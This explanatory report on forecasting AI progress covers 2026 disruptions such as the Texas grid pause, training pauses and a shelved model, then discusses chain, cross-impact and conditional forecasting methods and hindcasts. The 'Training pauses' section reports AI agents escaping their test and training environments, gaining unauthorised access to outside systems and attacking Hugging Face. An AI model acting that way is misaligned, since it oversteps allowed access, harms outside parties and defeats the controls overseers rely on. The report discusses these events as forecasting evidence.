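On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the main Texas grid. ERCOT, the grid operator, stopped letting new data centres of 75 megawatts or more draw power and postponed its first group study of large users. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) lists grid reliability, water and local communities' interests among the reasons. On 21 September, Abbott also halted state environmental permits for data centres. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* notes that days earlier the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, had voted to pause new data-centre applications.

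Texas was issuing permits again by 16 November, eight weeks after the halt. As of 28 November, almost four months after the grid pause began, National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* had found no public notice that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT's reports on the audit were due on 10 December.

*Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) gives a queue of more than 474 gigawatts, five times the state's record peak demand of 91 gigawatts, but many of those projects were never likely to go ahead. In September, ERCOT provisionally put 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and another 127.9 in a second tier, and excluded 302.2 gigawatts from the study. The top tier is probably the best measure of the capacity at serious risk of delay from the pause, and it is about a seventh of the 474-gigawatt queue.

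Most large projects also had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, ten days before the freeze, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $50 million for a one-gigawatt site, and under the draft rules a developer who withdrew would get back only a fifth of what remained after costs. Some developers could avoid the freeze by building outside ERCOT's region or generating all their own power on site, but they would pay more for power.

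No one has yet measured an effect of the pause on training compute, and there may be none to measure for a year or two, because training runs in 2026 used data centres that already had power. The forecasts that would show the delay may also change. Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that officials said the pause could affect ERCOT's next long-term forecast of electricity demand.

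### Training pauses and a shelved model

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got past the restrictions on their test and training environments and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, while smaller-scale training and testing continued (Profile.ru, *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*). Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable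 models, this time for 11 days, until 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

The consequences went beyond the pauses. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Nvidia led the creation of an alliance of more than 100 organisations to write shared security standards for agents. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the July attack, but also that the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Attributing everything that followed to one incident would therefore overstate how much a single event can set off.

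Anthropic had also found break-ins by its own models, so the common cause was broader than the Hugging Face attack. At around the same time, agents at several companies had become good enough at hacking to escape. This suggests that pauses are more likely when capabilities advance quickly, so a forecaster should give them a higher probability in fast scenarios than in slow ones.

The new safeguards may delay training more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring needs about 20% as much compute as the models being monitored. If that applied to all of a company's training, monitoring would use a sixth of its training compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, the company would need about seven weeks to make up the loss, compared with 25 days for OpenAI's two pauses together. This is an upper estimate, since the monitoring covers only some models.

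The pauses also had no visible effect on spending. Anthropic's compute bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, which included its pause. Companies pay for most of their chips whether or not a particular run goes ahead, and can use them for other work.

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of problems in internal safety tests. Epoch AI published tests of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so OpenAI's users waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got better results than GPT-6 Astra and costs customers 20% less per token. OpenAI didn't disclose what either model cost to train.

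### Whether a capability index can show a short pause

Epoch AI fitted its trend to models released up to June 2026 and extended it to project an index score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that day, scored 167. Progress therefore stayed close to its trend through a summer with a memory shortage, a freeze on grid connections in Texas and pauses at two leading companies.

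This is weak evidence that the events did no harm, because harm would hardly have shown up in the index. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves about 0.27 points a week, so a two-week delay lowers it by half a point and a 25-day delay by one point. The best model would have to fall 3.3 points below the trend to leave the 90% range, which would take a delay of about 12 weeks. Even if an event halved the rate of progress, the best model would take around six months to fall out of the range.

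Several other things would hide a pause:

- The frontier is the best score from any company, so a delay at one matters little if a rival releases a strong model.
- Training comes before release. Any effect of the September pause would appear in models released months later.
- The index dates a model by its release. The newsletter Data Points, in *GPT-5.6 will see a wider release this week*, reported that the US government had kept GPT-5.6 restricted to selected partners until July. Such a delay would look like slower progress even if training had continued as normal.
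- Epoch AI recalculates scores as new benchmark results arrive, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, and it adopted a new statistical model on 4 November. Comparisons across that date need scores from the same version.

The frontier went 96 days without a new record in late 2024 and another 104 days in early 2025, long before any of these pauses. The 86-day gap between Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, and GPT-6 Astra, the first model to beat it, is therefore weak evidence that the pauses had an effect.

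### Probabilities from a handful of cases

One memory shortage in four years gives only a very uncertain estimate of a 25% probability a year. If such events are independent and occur at a constant rate, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.006 to 1.4 a year, or from one in about 160 years to more than one a year.

Choosing cases after they have happened also distorts estimates of their probability. Suppose there are 50 different things that could disrupt AI development, each with a 2% chance every year. Over four years, we should expect about four of them to happen. Someone who estimates each probability from its record over those four years will give those four a 25% chance per year, more than ten times too high, and the other 46 no chance.

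Counting disruptions of any kind works somewhat better. Four harmful events in four years suggest a rate of about one a year, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 2.6. A forecaster could use this rate for a disruption of any kind and draw its severity separately. But the count depends on what we call an event. Three of the four also began after August 2025, and the AI boom contributed to all three, so the rate is probably higher now than in 2022 and may fall if the boom ends.

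Durations are also easy to underestimate. The disruptions with a known end lasted 11 days, two weeks and eight weeks. Those still going in late November 2026 had already lasted almost four months, 14 months and four years. Averaging only the finished ones would make disruptions look short because the long ones haven't ended. Statisticians call the unfinished cases censored and have methods that use their durations so far, but six cases are too few for any method to estimate typical durations well.

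Neither a war over Taiwan nor a collapse of investment occurred in the four years of the record. That is consistent, at the 95% level, with an annual probability as high as 53% for each. Laplace's rule, a common rule of thumb, adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, which gives 17%. Another rule adds a half to the events and one to the years, which gives 10%. These estimates differ only because the rules differ, so in practice the probabilities have to come from knowledge of politics and finance.

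Rare events can matter as much as common ones. An event with a 2% chance each year of delaying progress by three years causes an average delay of about 22 days per year, close to the combined length of OpenAI's two pauses.

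## Event chains and conditional judgements

Estimating the probability of each rare event separately ignores how events such as a war and an investment slump affect one another. Some forecasters therefore ask for conditional probabilities, such as how likely an investment slump is if a war has already started. Enough of these judgements give a joint distribution without anyone having to guess a correlation coefficient. But conditional probabilities are easy to get wrong, and multiplying them compounds the errors.

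### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The best-known AI forecast of this kind is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges gave AGI by 2043 a probability of roughly 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already in large-scale use, which is a much stricter requirement than one expensive system that can do what people do.

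They divided the forecast into ten steps and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones succeed:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability if the earlier steps succeed | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| AGI can do an hour of human work for less than $25 | 16% | 3.8% |
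| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for instance by advising caution | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

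The lowest number, 16%, depends on how much computation AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central estimate, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need within four orders of magnitude of that. They thought computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by at most about two orders of magnitude in 15 years. On these estimates, AGI is likely to be cheap only if it needs far less computation than a brain.

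They estimated some of the later steps by combining smaller judgements. For war, they multiplied a 40% chance of a severe war by a 75% chance that it would delay transformative AGI past the deadline, to get a 30% chance of derailment. They had leaned towards about 30% for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war, but raised the total because a country that saw a rival close to AGI might attack. Similarly, they expected progress towards AGI to make strict regulation more likely.

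### What the chain rule requires

Multiplying conditional probabilities is exact. For three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

and the same pattern continues for any number of events. This is the chain rule, and it doesn't assume that the events are independent. However, each probability has to take full account of the successes before it, and people find that hard.

Suppose a project has ten steps and each has a 60% chance of success. If the steps are independent, all ten succeed with a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Now suppose that in half of all possible worlds the project is easy and each step has a 90% chance, while in the other half it is hard and each step has a 30% chance. Someone who knows nothing else still gives any single step 60%. But the chance that all ten succeed is

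(0.9¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰) ÷ 2 = 17%

or almost 30 times as high. The chain rule gives the same answer with the right conditional probabilities. Success at step one is evidence of an easy world, so step two has a 75% chance, step three 84% and step four 88%. From then on it is close to 90%. A forecaster who writes down 60% ten times has given the right probability for each step alone but the wrong one for nearly every place in the chain.

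The two worlds could also stand for two theories of AI, one held by the forecaster and one by a critic. If several steps that the forecaster thought unlikely succeed, this is evidence for the critic's theory, and the forecaster should raise the probability of the remaining steps. The numbers in the table imply a 3.8% chance that the first three steps all succeed. If they did, there would be good reason to doubt the views behind the other seven numbers.

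Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In a well-known example from 2015, Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and 50% is then too low for the sixth. Reluctance to give high probabilities can also make the final estimate too low. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for any stage can't get more than 11% for a chain of ten, however likely the outcome.

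Long chains can work well when the conditional probabilities can be estimated from data. An online shop can estimate the share of visitors who buy something by multiplying the share who open a product page, the share of those who put something in the basket, and the share of those who pay. The shop measures each share among visitors who completed the earlier stages, so it doesn't have to imagine how they would behave. Forecasters have no such data on worlds in which cheap AGI already exists, so they have to rely on judgement for probabilities that are conditional on it.

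### Regulation, Taiwan and the deadline

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the fallacy and argued that they had avoided it. They said their probabilities for chips and power were much higher than they would have been without the earlier successes, and that they had raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation. Critics replied that some of the adjustments were too small or in the wrong direction.

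One objection concerns regulation. Strict rules would slow both algorithms and hardware, so worlds in which both have already succeeded are disproportionately worlds without strict rules. Suppose strict regulation has a 30% chance at the outset and cuts the chance of completing the five technical steps to a third. Among the worlds that complete them, the share with strict regulation is then

(0.3 × ⅓) ÷ (0.3 × ⅓ + 0.7) = 12.5%

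and the chance of avoiding it is 87.5% instead of 70%. The effect that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind, that progress provokes regulation, works in the opposite direction. The chain needs the net result of the two.

The critics made a similar point about Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If chip production has grown massively, many of the new factories are probably elsewhere, so a war over Taiwan would do less damage to the chip supply.

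In the discussion that followed, Sanders explained that the chain had two parts. The first five steps give the chance of reaching transformative AGI if nothing derails progress. The last five give the chance that nothing derails it in a world that is otherwise on track. This answers much of the objection about regulation, because a world can be on track and still get strict rules. It doesn't answer the objection about Taiwan, because a world on track has built the factories. Sanders accepted that point and said their estimate might depend too much on where companies make chips today.

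Splitting the chain this way creates a timing problem. If a war could derail progress at any point in the 20 years, then for most of that period AGI doesn't exist yet and can't be a reason for war. If the war comes after AGI arrives, only a few years remain before the deadline. Sanders replied that expensive AGI would probably come well before the transformative kind. How much that helps depends on the length of the gap, which a chain of yes-or-no steps can't represent. A simulation that drew an arrival date, a date for the war and the length of the delay would handle this better.

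None of these objections changes the answer much. Even if all five derailments were impossible, the product would rise only from 0.4% to 1.1%. Raising each of the five technical probabilities by half would bring it to 3.0%, so disagreement about technology matters more than disagreement about derailments.

### A requirement shared by chips and power

For one pair of events, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did work out the dependence explicitly. AGI that needs a lot of computation needs many chips and also many power stations. They considered seven possible requirements, gave each the same weight, and estimated the chance of meeting each one. (A wafer is the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts chips.)

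| Wafers needed | Enough chips | Enough power | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 1 million | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 10 million | 50% | 67% | 34% |
| 100 million | 10% | 33% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 5% | 5% | under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Average | 51% | 57% | 46% |

The joint probability is 46%, higher than the 29% obtained by multiplying the two averages, because the cases with enough chips are mostly the same cases as those with enough power. The correlation comes from the shared requirement, just as it comes from a shared risk in the risk driver method.

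The probability in each row is still the product of the chances for chips and power, which treats the two as independent. If their successes overlapped as much as those chances allow, the average would be 51%. Most of the dependence therefore comes from uncertainty about the requirement, which the table already includes.

The same requirement affects the earlier step about cost, because AGI that needs little computation is also cheap to run. If knowing that AGI costs less than $25 an hour ruled out the three largest requirements, the remaining rows would average 79%, so the choice to weight the rows equally matters a good deal.

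Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggested a simple correction for readers who think that several steps nearly always succeed or fail together: keep the probability of the least likely step and set the others to 100%. Doing this for the five technical steps gives 16%, which the five derailments reduce to 6%. This is about the highest estimate that correlation alone can produce, and it assumes that the original numbers didn't already allow for correlation. It is 15 times the published result but still below the judges' range.

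### Routes outside the chain

A chain gives the probability of only the path on which every step succeeds. If another path leads to the same outcome, the forecaster has to add its probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders responded to this problem by saying that they had kept the steps general and assumed no particular algorithm. They firmly assumed only that transformative AGI by 2043 would run on ordinary semiconductor chips.

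One critic noticed that the chain includes events that could push progress off track but none that could push it back on, such as a race between countries, an investment boom, or a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI. If each of these three has a 5% chance of speeding up progress enough when it would otherwise be too slow, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%, and the total probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, the total is still more than 3%.

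This calculation's weak point is that most worlds that miss the deadline might miss it by decades, and no investment boom could rescue those. But the rescue probabilities apply to 99% of worlds, so even very small probabilities account for most of the result. Sanders agreed that they hadn't given these scenarios explicit probabilities, and that doing so reasonably leads to much higher numbers.

Another problem matters more for forecasts that use effective compute. A chain requires enough algorithmic progress *and* enough computation, but each can partly replace the other. Suppose that algorithms and hardware will each gain either one or three orders of magnitude, with even odds. The milestone needs four in total. A forecaster who splits this equally, and requires at least two from each, changes the question:

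| Condition | Probability if independent | Probability if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Each driver gains at least two orders of magnitude | 25% | 50% |
| The two together gain at least four | 75% | 50% |

When the drivers are independent, the chain gives a third of the correct probability, because it counts a large gain in one driver and a small gain in the other as a failure, even when the large gain makes up for the small one. Correlation makes success more likely in the first row, as it did for the limits on power and chips, but less likely in the second row, where one driver can make up for the other.

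The framework can produce a substantial probability even from a long chain of steps. For 2100, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got 41% after dropping the step about fast learning and raising the probabilities of the others to between 75% and 99%. This result is not evidence that their numbers for 2043 are right, because with 57 more years nearly every step becomes likely and errors in the conditional probabilities have less effect.

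### Cross-impact analysis

Events in a chain must occur in a fixed order, whereas cross-impact analysis has no such requirement and lets every event change the probability of every other. According to the Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method*, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966 after asking whether a forecast could be based on people's views about how future events interact. They first made it into a game for Kaiser Aluminum, in which players rolled a special die to decide whether an event happened, and earlier events changed the odds of later ones. In 1968, a computer program at the University of California, Los Angeles, replaced the die rolls.

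A typical analysis now works like this:

1. Experts choose the events, usually 10 to 40 of them.
2. They give each event an initial probability.
3. They fill in a matrix that gives, for every pair, the new probability of one event if the other happens. Ten events need 90 entries and forty need 1,560.
4. The analyst checks that the numbers are consistent with one another.
5. A computer picks an event at random, decides by a random draw whether it happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the others. It continues until it has settled every event, then repeats the whole process many times.

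The results show how often each combination of events occurs. A forecaster could use these frequencies to decide which shocks coincide in a given run of the risk driver method, whose basic form treats the risks as independent.

The consistency check in step four often finds real contradictions. Suppose experts give an investment slump a 20% chance and a chip shortage a 30% chance. They also think that a slump would cut the chance of a shortage to 10%, because AI companies would order fewer chips. If the analyst leaves it at 30% in worlds without a slump, the total chance of a shortage is

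0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%

and not the 30% that the experts gave. To keep 30% overall, the chance of a shortage without a slump has to be 35%.

The matrix also needs the reverse entry, the chance of a slump if there is a shortage. The earlier numbers determine it. A slump and a shortage occur together in 2% of worlds and a shortage occurs in 30%, so the entry has to be 2 ÷ 30, or about 7%. But experts may well want to write 25%, because a shortage raises costs and could frighten investors.

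Both views can be right if they are about different times. A slump this year makes a shortage next year less likely, while a shortage this year makes a slump next year more likely. A single pair of undated events can't represent both effects. In the 1970s, researchers developed versions of the method that added time series or used conditional probabilities more strictly.

Even a consistent matrix does not fully determine the joint distribution. If three events each have a 50% chance and every pair is independent, the chance that all three happen can still be anything from 0 to 25%. The result therefore depends on the rule a program uses to combine several adjustments, and two programs could get different results from the same matrix. This matters for the worst cases, when three or four shocks coincide.

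Intelligence analysts often use a simpler version in which they mark each pair as enhancing, inhibiting or unrelated. It is quicker and can include conditions such as public opinion, but it doesn't produce the probabilities that a simulation needs.

### Conditional trees

With 40 events, most of the 1,560 entries will make little difference. The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees to find the few questions that matter, and has tried the method on the debate about AI risk. An interviewer starts with a distant outcome and asks an expert which nearer event would most change their forecast of it. The expert then gives the probability of that event and two new forecasts of the outcome, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. The interviewer builds the tree by repeating the question within each branch.

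Ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 possible paths. A chain like the one above covers only the path on which every answer is favourable. A full tree covers all the paths but needs 1,023 probabilities for the questions alone, so in practice people extend only the branches that seem important.

To choose between questions, a forecaster can calculate how far each would move the forecast on average. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 20% chance by 2035 and considers two events that could happen by 2028:

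| | Probability of the event | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes a project that takes people weeks | 30% | 40% | 11.4% | 12 points |
| A theoretical breakthrough makes training vastly cheaper | 2% | 60% | 19.2% | 1.6 points |

The breakthrough would change the forecast more if it happened, but it probably won't, and its absence would barely change the forecast. So the other question is over seven times as informative. In both rows, the two forecasts average to the original 20% when weighted by the probability of each outcome. If an expert's answers don't do this, either the original forecast or one of the new ones is wrong.

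*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under the direction of human researchers, similarly recommends that government officials agree in advance on observable events that would make them reconsider their plans. Its examples include AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on scenarios in which advanced AI is far away.

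### Conditional questions on forecasting platforms

Some forecasting platforms ask conditional questions directly, usually in pairs, such as "If China invades Taiwan by 2030, will AI reach this milestone by 2035?" and "If China doesn't invade Taiwan by 2030, will AI reach this milestone by 2035?" Once the condition is settled, the platform cancels the question whose condition was false and later scores the other.

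Conditional questions work poorly when the condition is unlikely, because forecasters have little reason to work on a forecast that the platform will probably cancel. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite six superforecasters who in 2021 gave a median 14% chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. The group also gave a 75% chance that the United States would try to sink Chinese ships if China invaded. If an invasion is no more likely than such a conflict, there is at most about a one-in-seven chance that the 75% forecast can be checked. Forecasts about severe shared events are the hardest to check, although they affect the tail of an AI forecast the most.

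The answers would still be useful to someone building a simulation. Suppose forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 14%, and the chance of reaching the milestone at 30% with an invasion and 50% without one. The overall chance of reaching the milestone is then 0.14 × 30% + 0.86 × 50%, or about 47%. The risk of an invasion lowers the overall forecast by only three points, but the forecast is 20 points lower with an invasion than without one. An unconditional forecast of 47% would not show this difference.

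### Conditional probabilities and causes

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that one reason governments make so little use of forecasts is that they want to know what their decisions would change. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a policy would raise or lower that chance. The paper therefore recommends that forecasters organise their work around conditional questions, such as how AI timelines change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, and combine this with scenario planning.

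Conditional forecasts are more useful for planning than a single date, but they don't show what a policy would cause. The condition can carry information about the world as well as change it. Suppose AI progress will be either fast or slow, with even odds, and a government may pass a law that restricts training:

| | Chance that the law passes | Chance of the milestone without the law | Chance of the milestone with the law |
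|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Slow progress | 10% | 20% | 10% |

The law lowers the chance of the milestone by ten points whether progress is fast or slow. But lawmakers mostly act when progress is fast, so if the law has passed, progress is probably fast. A forecaster who knows only whether the law passed should therefore give the milestone a 61% chance if it passed and 38% if it failed. Treating the difference between these forecasts as the law's effect would wrongly suggest that restricting training speeds up AI.

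An investor who wants to forecast the future from whether the law passes should use 61% and 38%. A lawmaker deciding how to vote needs to know the effect of passing the law. Averaged over fast and slow progress, passing it lowers the chance from 50% to 40%.

The distinction also matters in a simulation. If the model already draws fast or slow progress at random, the modeller should make the law more likely in fast runs and enter its effect as minus ten points. The simulation will then produce the positive correlation between the law and the milestone by itself. Entering the forecasters' 61% and 38% as the effect of the law would count the difference between fast and slow runs twice and give the law's effect the wrong sign. If the model doesn't distinguish fast from slow progress, 61% and 38% are the right inputs for a forecast, but the model would still be unsuitable for guiding policy.

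Experts who fill in a cross-impact matrix face the same ambiguity. They may be asked, for example, for the chance of a slump if there is a chip shortage. One expert may think about how a shortage affects investors and give a high number. Another may reason that shortages happen during booms, when a slump is far off, and give a low one. They can differ in this way even if they hold the same beliefs about shortages and slumps, so the question has to specify whether the answer should reflect only the effects of a shortage or also the conditions in which shortages usually occur.

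More specific conditions can bring a forecast closer to the causal effect. In the example, a platform could ask about the milestone separately for fast and slow progress, each with and without the law, and each difference would be the correct ten points. But forecasters would have to know to separate out the speed of progress, and there may be other common causes that nobody has thought of. The extra conditions also make each question more likely to be cancelled. Slow progress and the law occur together in only 5% of cases, so the platform would cancel that question 19 times out of 20.

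## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Unconditional forecasts are easier to check because the date they name eventually arrives, but for most AI forecasts it hasn't yet. Researchers can get more evidence by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only data from before a past date and comparing it with what happened afterward.

### Forecast errors for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, hindcast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

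this year's log cost = last year's log cost + average yearly change + shock

In a random walk, forecast errors accumulate because every shock permanently changes the level from which later changes start. One bad year would have no effect on the next if costs only scattered around a fixed trend line.

The error of a forecast τ years ahead has two sources. The first is the shocks of those τ years, which contribute τK² to the variance, where K is the standard deviation of one year's shock. The second is the average change, which the forecaster has estimated from only m past changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and the same mistake repeats every year, so it contributes τ²K²/m. Together,

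variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

When the trend is estimated from five past yearly changes, the typical forecast error is 1.1K after one year and 10K after twenty, where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. If the forecast covers more years than the data, error in the estimated trend adds more variance than all the future shocks combined.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on the five latest yearly changes. The errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They could match the results by assuming that 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change.

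The study probably makes trend forecasting look better than it is because of how it selected technologies. It began with 66 and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop.

Errors in past technology forecasts are large enough to matter for AI. Technologies that improved faster also had larger random shocks. For a technology that improves 1.4-fold a year, roughly the rate of AI hardware price-performance, Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives a standard deviation of yearly shocks to log cost (K) of about 0.28. With ten years of data, the trend forecast is a 5.4-fold gain over five years, and about two-thirds of outcomes should lie between twofold and fourteenfold. Over the same five years, Epoch AI's 90% interval for average growth from 2023 to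 2025 would give a narrower range of 4.7-fold to 12.6-fold, because it covers uncertainty about past growth but not future shocks.

These hindcasts test one technology at a time, so they don't test correlation. When Farmer and Lafond calculate the chance that solar panels become cheaper than a rival technology, they assume that the two costs move independently. Their calculation uses the difference between the two log costs, so a positive correlation would narrow the range. Forecasters add the logarithms of AI drivers, so a positive correlation between those drivers would widen the range.

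### Dollar-cost forecasts and their fate

Cottier made an early forecast of AI training costs at Epoch AI in 2023. A simple extrapolation started from the $3.27 million cost of training Minerva, Google's language model for mathematics, and assumed growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the largest training run would cost $233 billion (1% of 2021 US GDP) by 2032. Cottier thought growth would slow, and preferred a forecast that started at $380 million in 2025, grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and passed $233 billion in 2040.

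Others expected costs to rise sooner. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports that in August 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024, and perhaps a $10 billion model by 2025. Meyer also cites an Epoch AI projection of $140 billion in hardware costs by 2030, which Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, called "a naive extrapolation".

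| Forecast | Made in | Best current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $380 million in 2025 (90% range: $55 million to $1.5 billion) | 2023 | $500 million for Grok 4, July 2025 |
| Over $1 billion in 2024, perhaps $10 billion by 2025 | 2023 | No published estimate of a final run above $1 billion |
| Over $1 billion by 2027 (Cottier and colleagues) | 2024 | No published estimate for the largest runs of 2026 |
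| $140 billion in hardware by 2030 | 2024 | Not yet due |
| $233 billion in 2040 | 2023 | Not yet due |

Cottier's forecast for 2025 was good, but its range spanned a factor of 27, so it was likely to include the actual value. The forecast growth rate looks too low so far. Costs have grown by about 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, above the forecast's 90% range of 0.1 to 0.3. But Cottier meant the rate as an average over the whole period until transformative AI, so a few years of faster growth don't refute it.

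The simple extrapolation shows how errors can cancel. It started from Minerva, which was much cheaper than GPT-4, a model OpenAI trained the same year, so it implied a cost of about $100 million in mid-2025, a fifth of Grok 4's. But it also assumed faster growth than the 2.4-fold a year that researchers later measured. If costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's level, they will reach $233 billion in 2032, the same year as in the simple extrapolation.

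The projection of $1 billion by 2027 is probably on course. If the cost of the largest run kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's, it would double in under ten months and would have passed $1 billion in the spring of 2026. This estimate extends the same trend, so it is not independent evidence that the projection came true.

Whether Amodei was right depends on the definition of cost. Grok 4's final run cost about $500 million, a twentieth of the $10 billion he forecast. But GPT-4's hardware cost about 20 times as much to buy as its final run cost, and at that ratio a $500 million run needs $10 billion of hardware. The ratio for Grok 4 is probably lower, because longer runs use up more of the hardware's value. The same ambiguity affects the $140 billion projection. Starting from Grok 4's level, the cost of a final run would reach $40 billion in 2030 if it grew 2.4-fold each year, and $120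 billion if it tripled each year, the rate Meyer reports from Sevilla. Buying the cluster could cost several times as much.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters, about AI's drivers as well as its dangers. It closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar compared their answers with the inputs that Epoch AI chose in 2023 for its Direct Approach model, and later estimates can now stand beside both:

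| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI's inputs | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $60 million by the end of 2024 | $60 million in 2023 | About $390 million for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91% | About 140% |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency (orders of magnitude) | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 | 0.21 to 0.65 | About 0.5 to 0.8 |

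The superforecasters' figure of $35 million for 2024 was probably already too low when they gave it, since OpenAI had by then trained GPT-4 for an estimated $40 million to $50 million, though nobody outside the company knew that. The superforecasters' growth rates are averages up to 2050, so fast growth in the first few years doesn't strictly refute them. But $35 million growing at 11% a year would reach only about $530 million in 2050, roughly what Grok 4 cost to train in 2025.

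Epoch AI's range for spending growth was also too low, even though it came from historical data. Its range for algorithmic progress has done better, but that comparison is less direct because the tournament asked how efficiently developers could train an image classifier, while the later estimates concern language models. One team noticed that nobody had submitted an entry to the leaderboard that tracked the image classifiers. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that progress on that measure would stall without learning anything about AI progress in general.

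Some teams expected spending to grow slowly because better algorithms would offset the growth of models. One reason given for slow algorithmic progress was that developers were concentrating on very large models instead of efficiency. Each argument implies a negative correlation, with one driver fast when the other is slow, yet the median forecasts were slow for both. The teams were asked about each driver separately, so their forecasts could reflect both arguments in full.

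The participants' answers about milestones were also inconsistent. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. With their own inputs, the Direct Approach model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Most of them would have rejected that model's assumptions, as Hadshar points out, so better forecasts of spending and algorithms might not have changed their view of the milestone much.

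### Dates that keep moving

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI directly, because it hasn't arrived, but older predictions give little reason for confidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a study of 95 predictions of AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

AI Futures Project is more positive about forecasts based on computing power. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which looked extreme then but no longer does. But those dates haven't passed, and people remember them partly because their predictions still look plausible. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the same method in 1988 to predict AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

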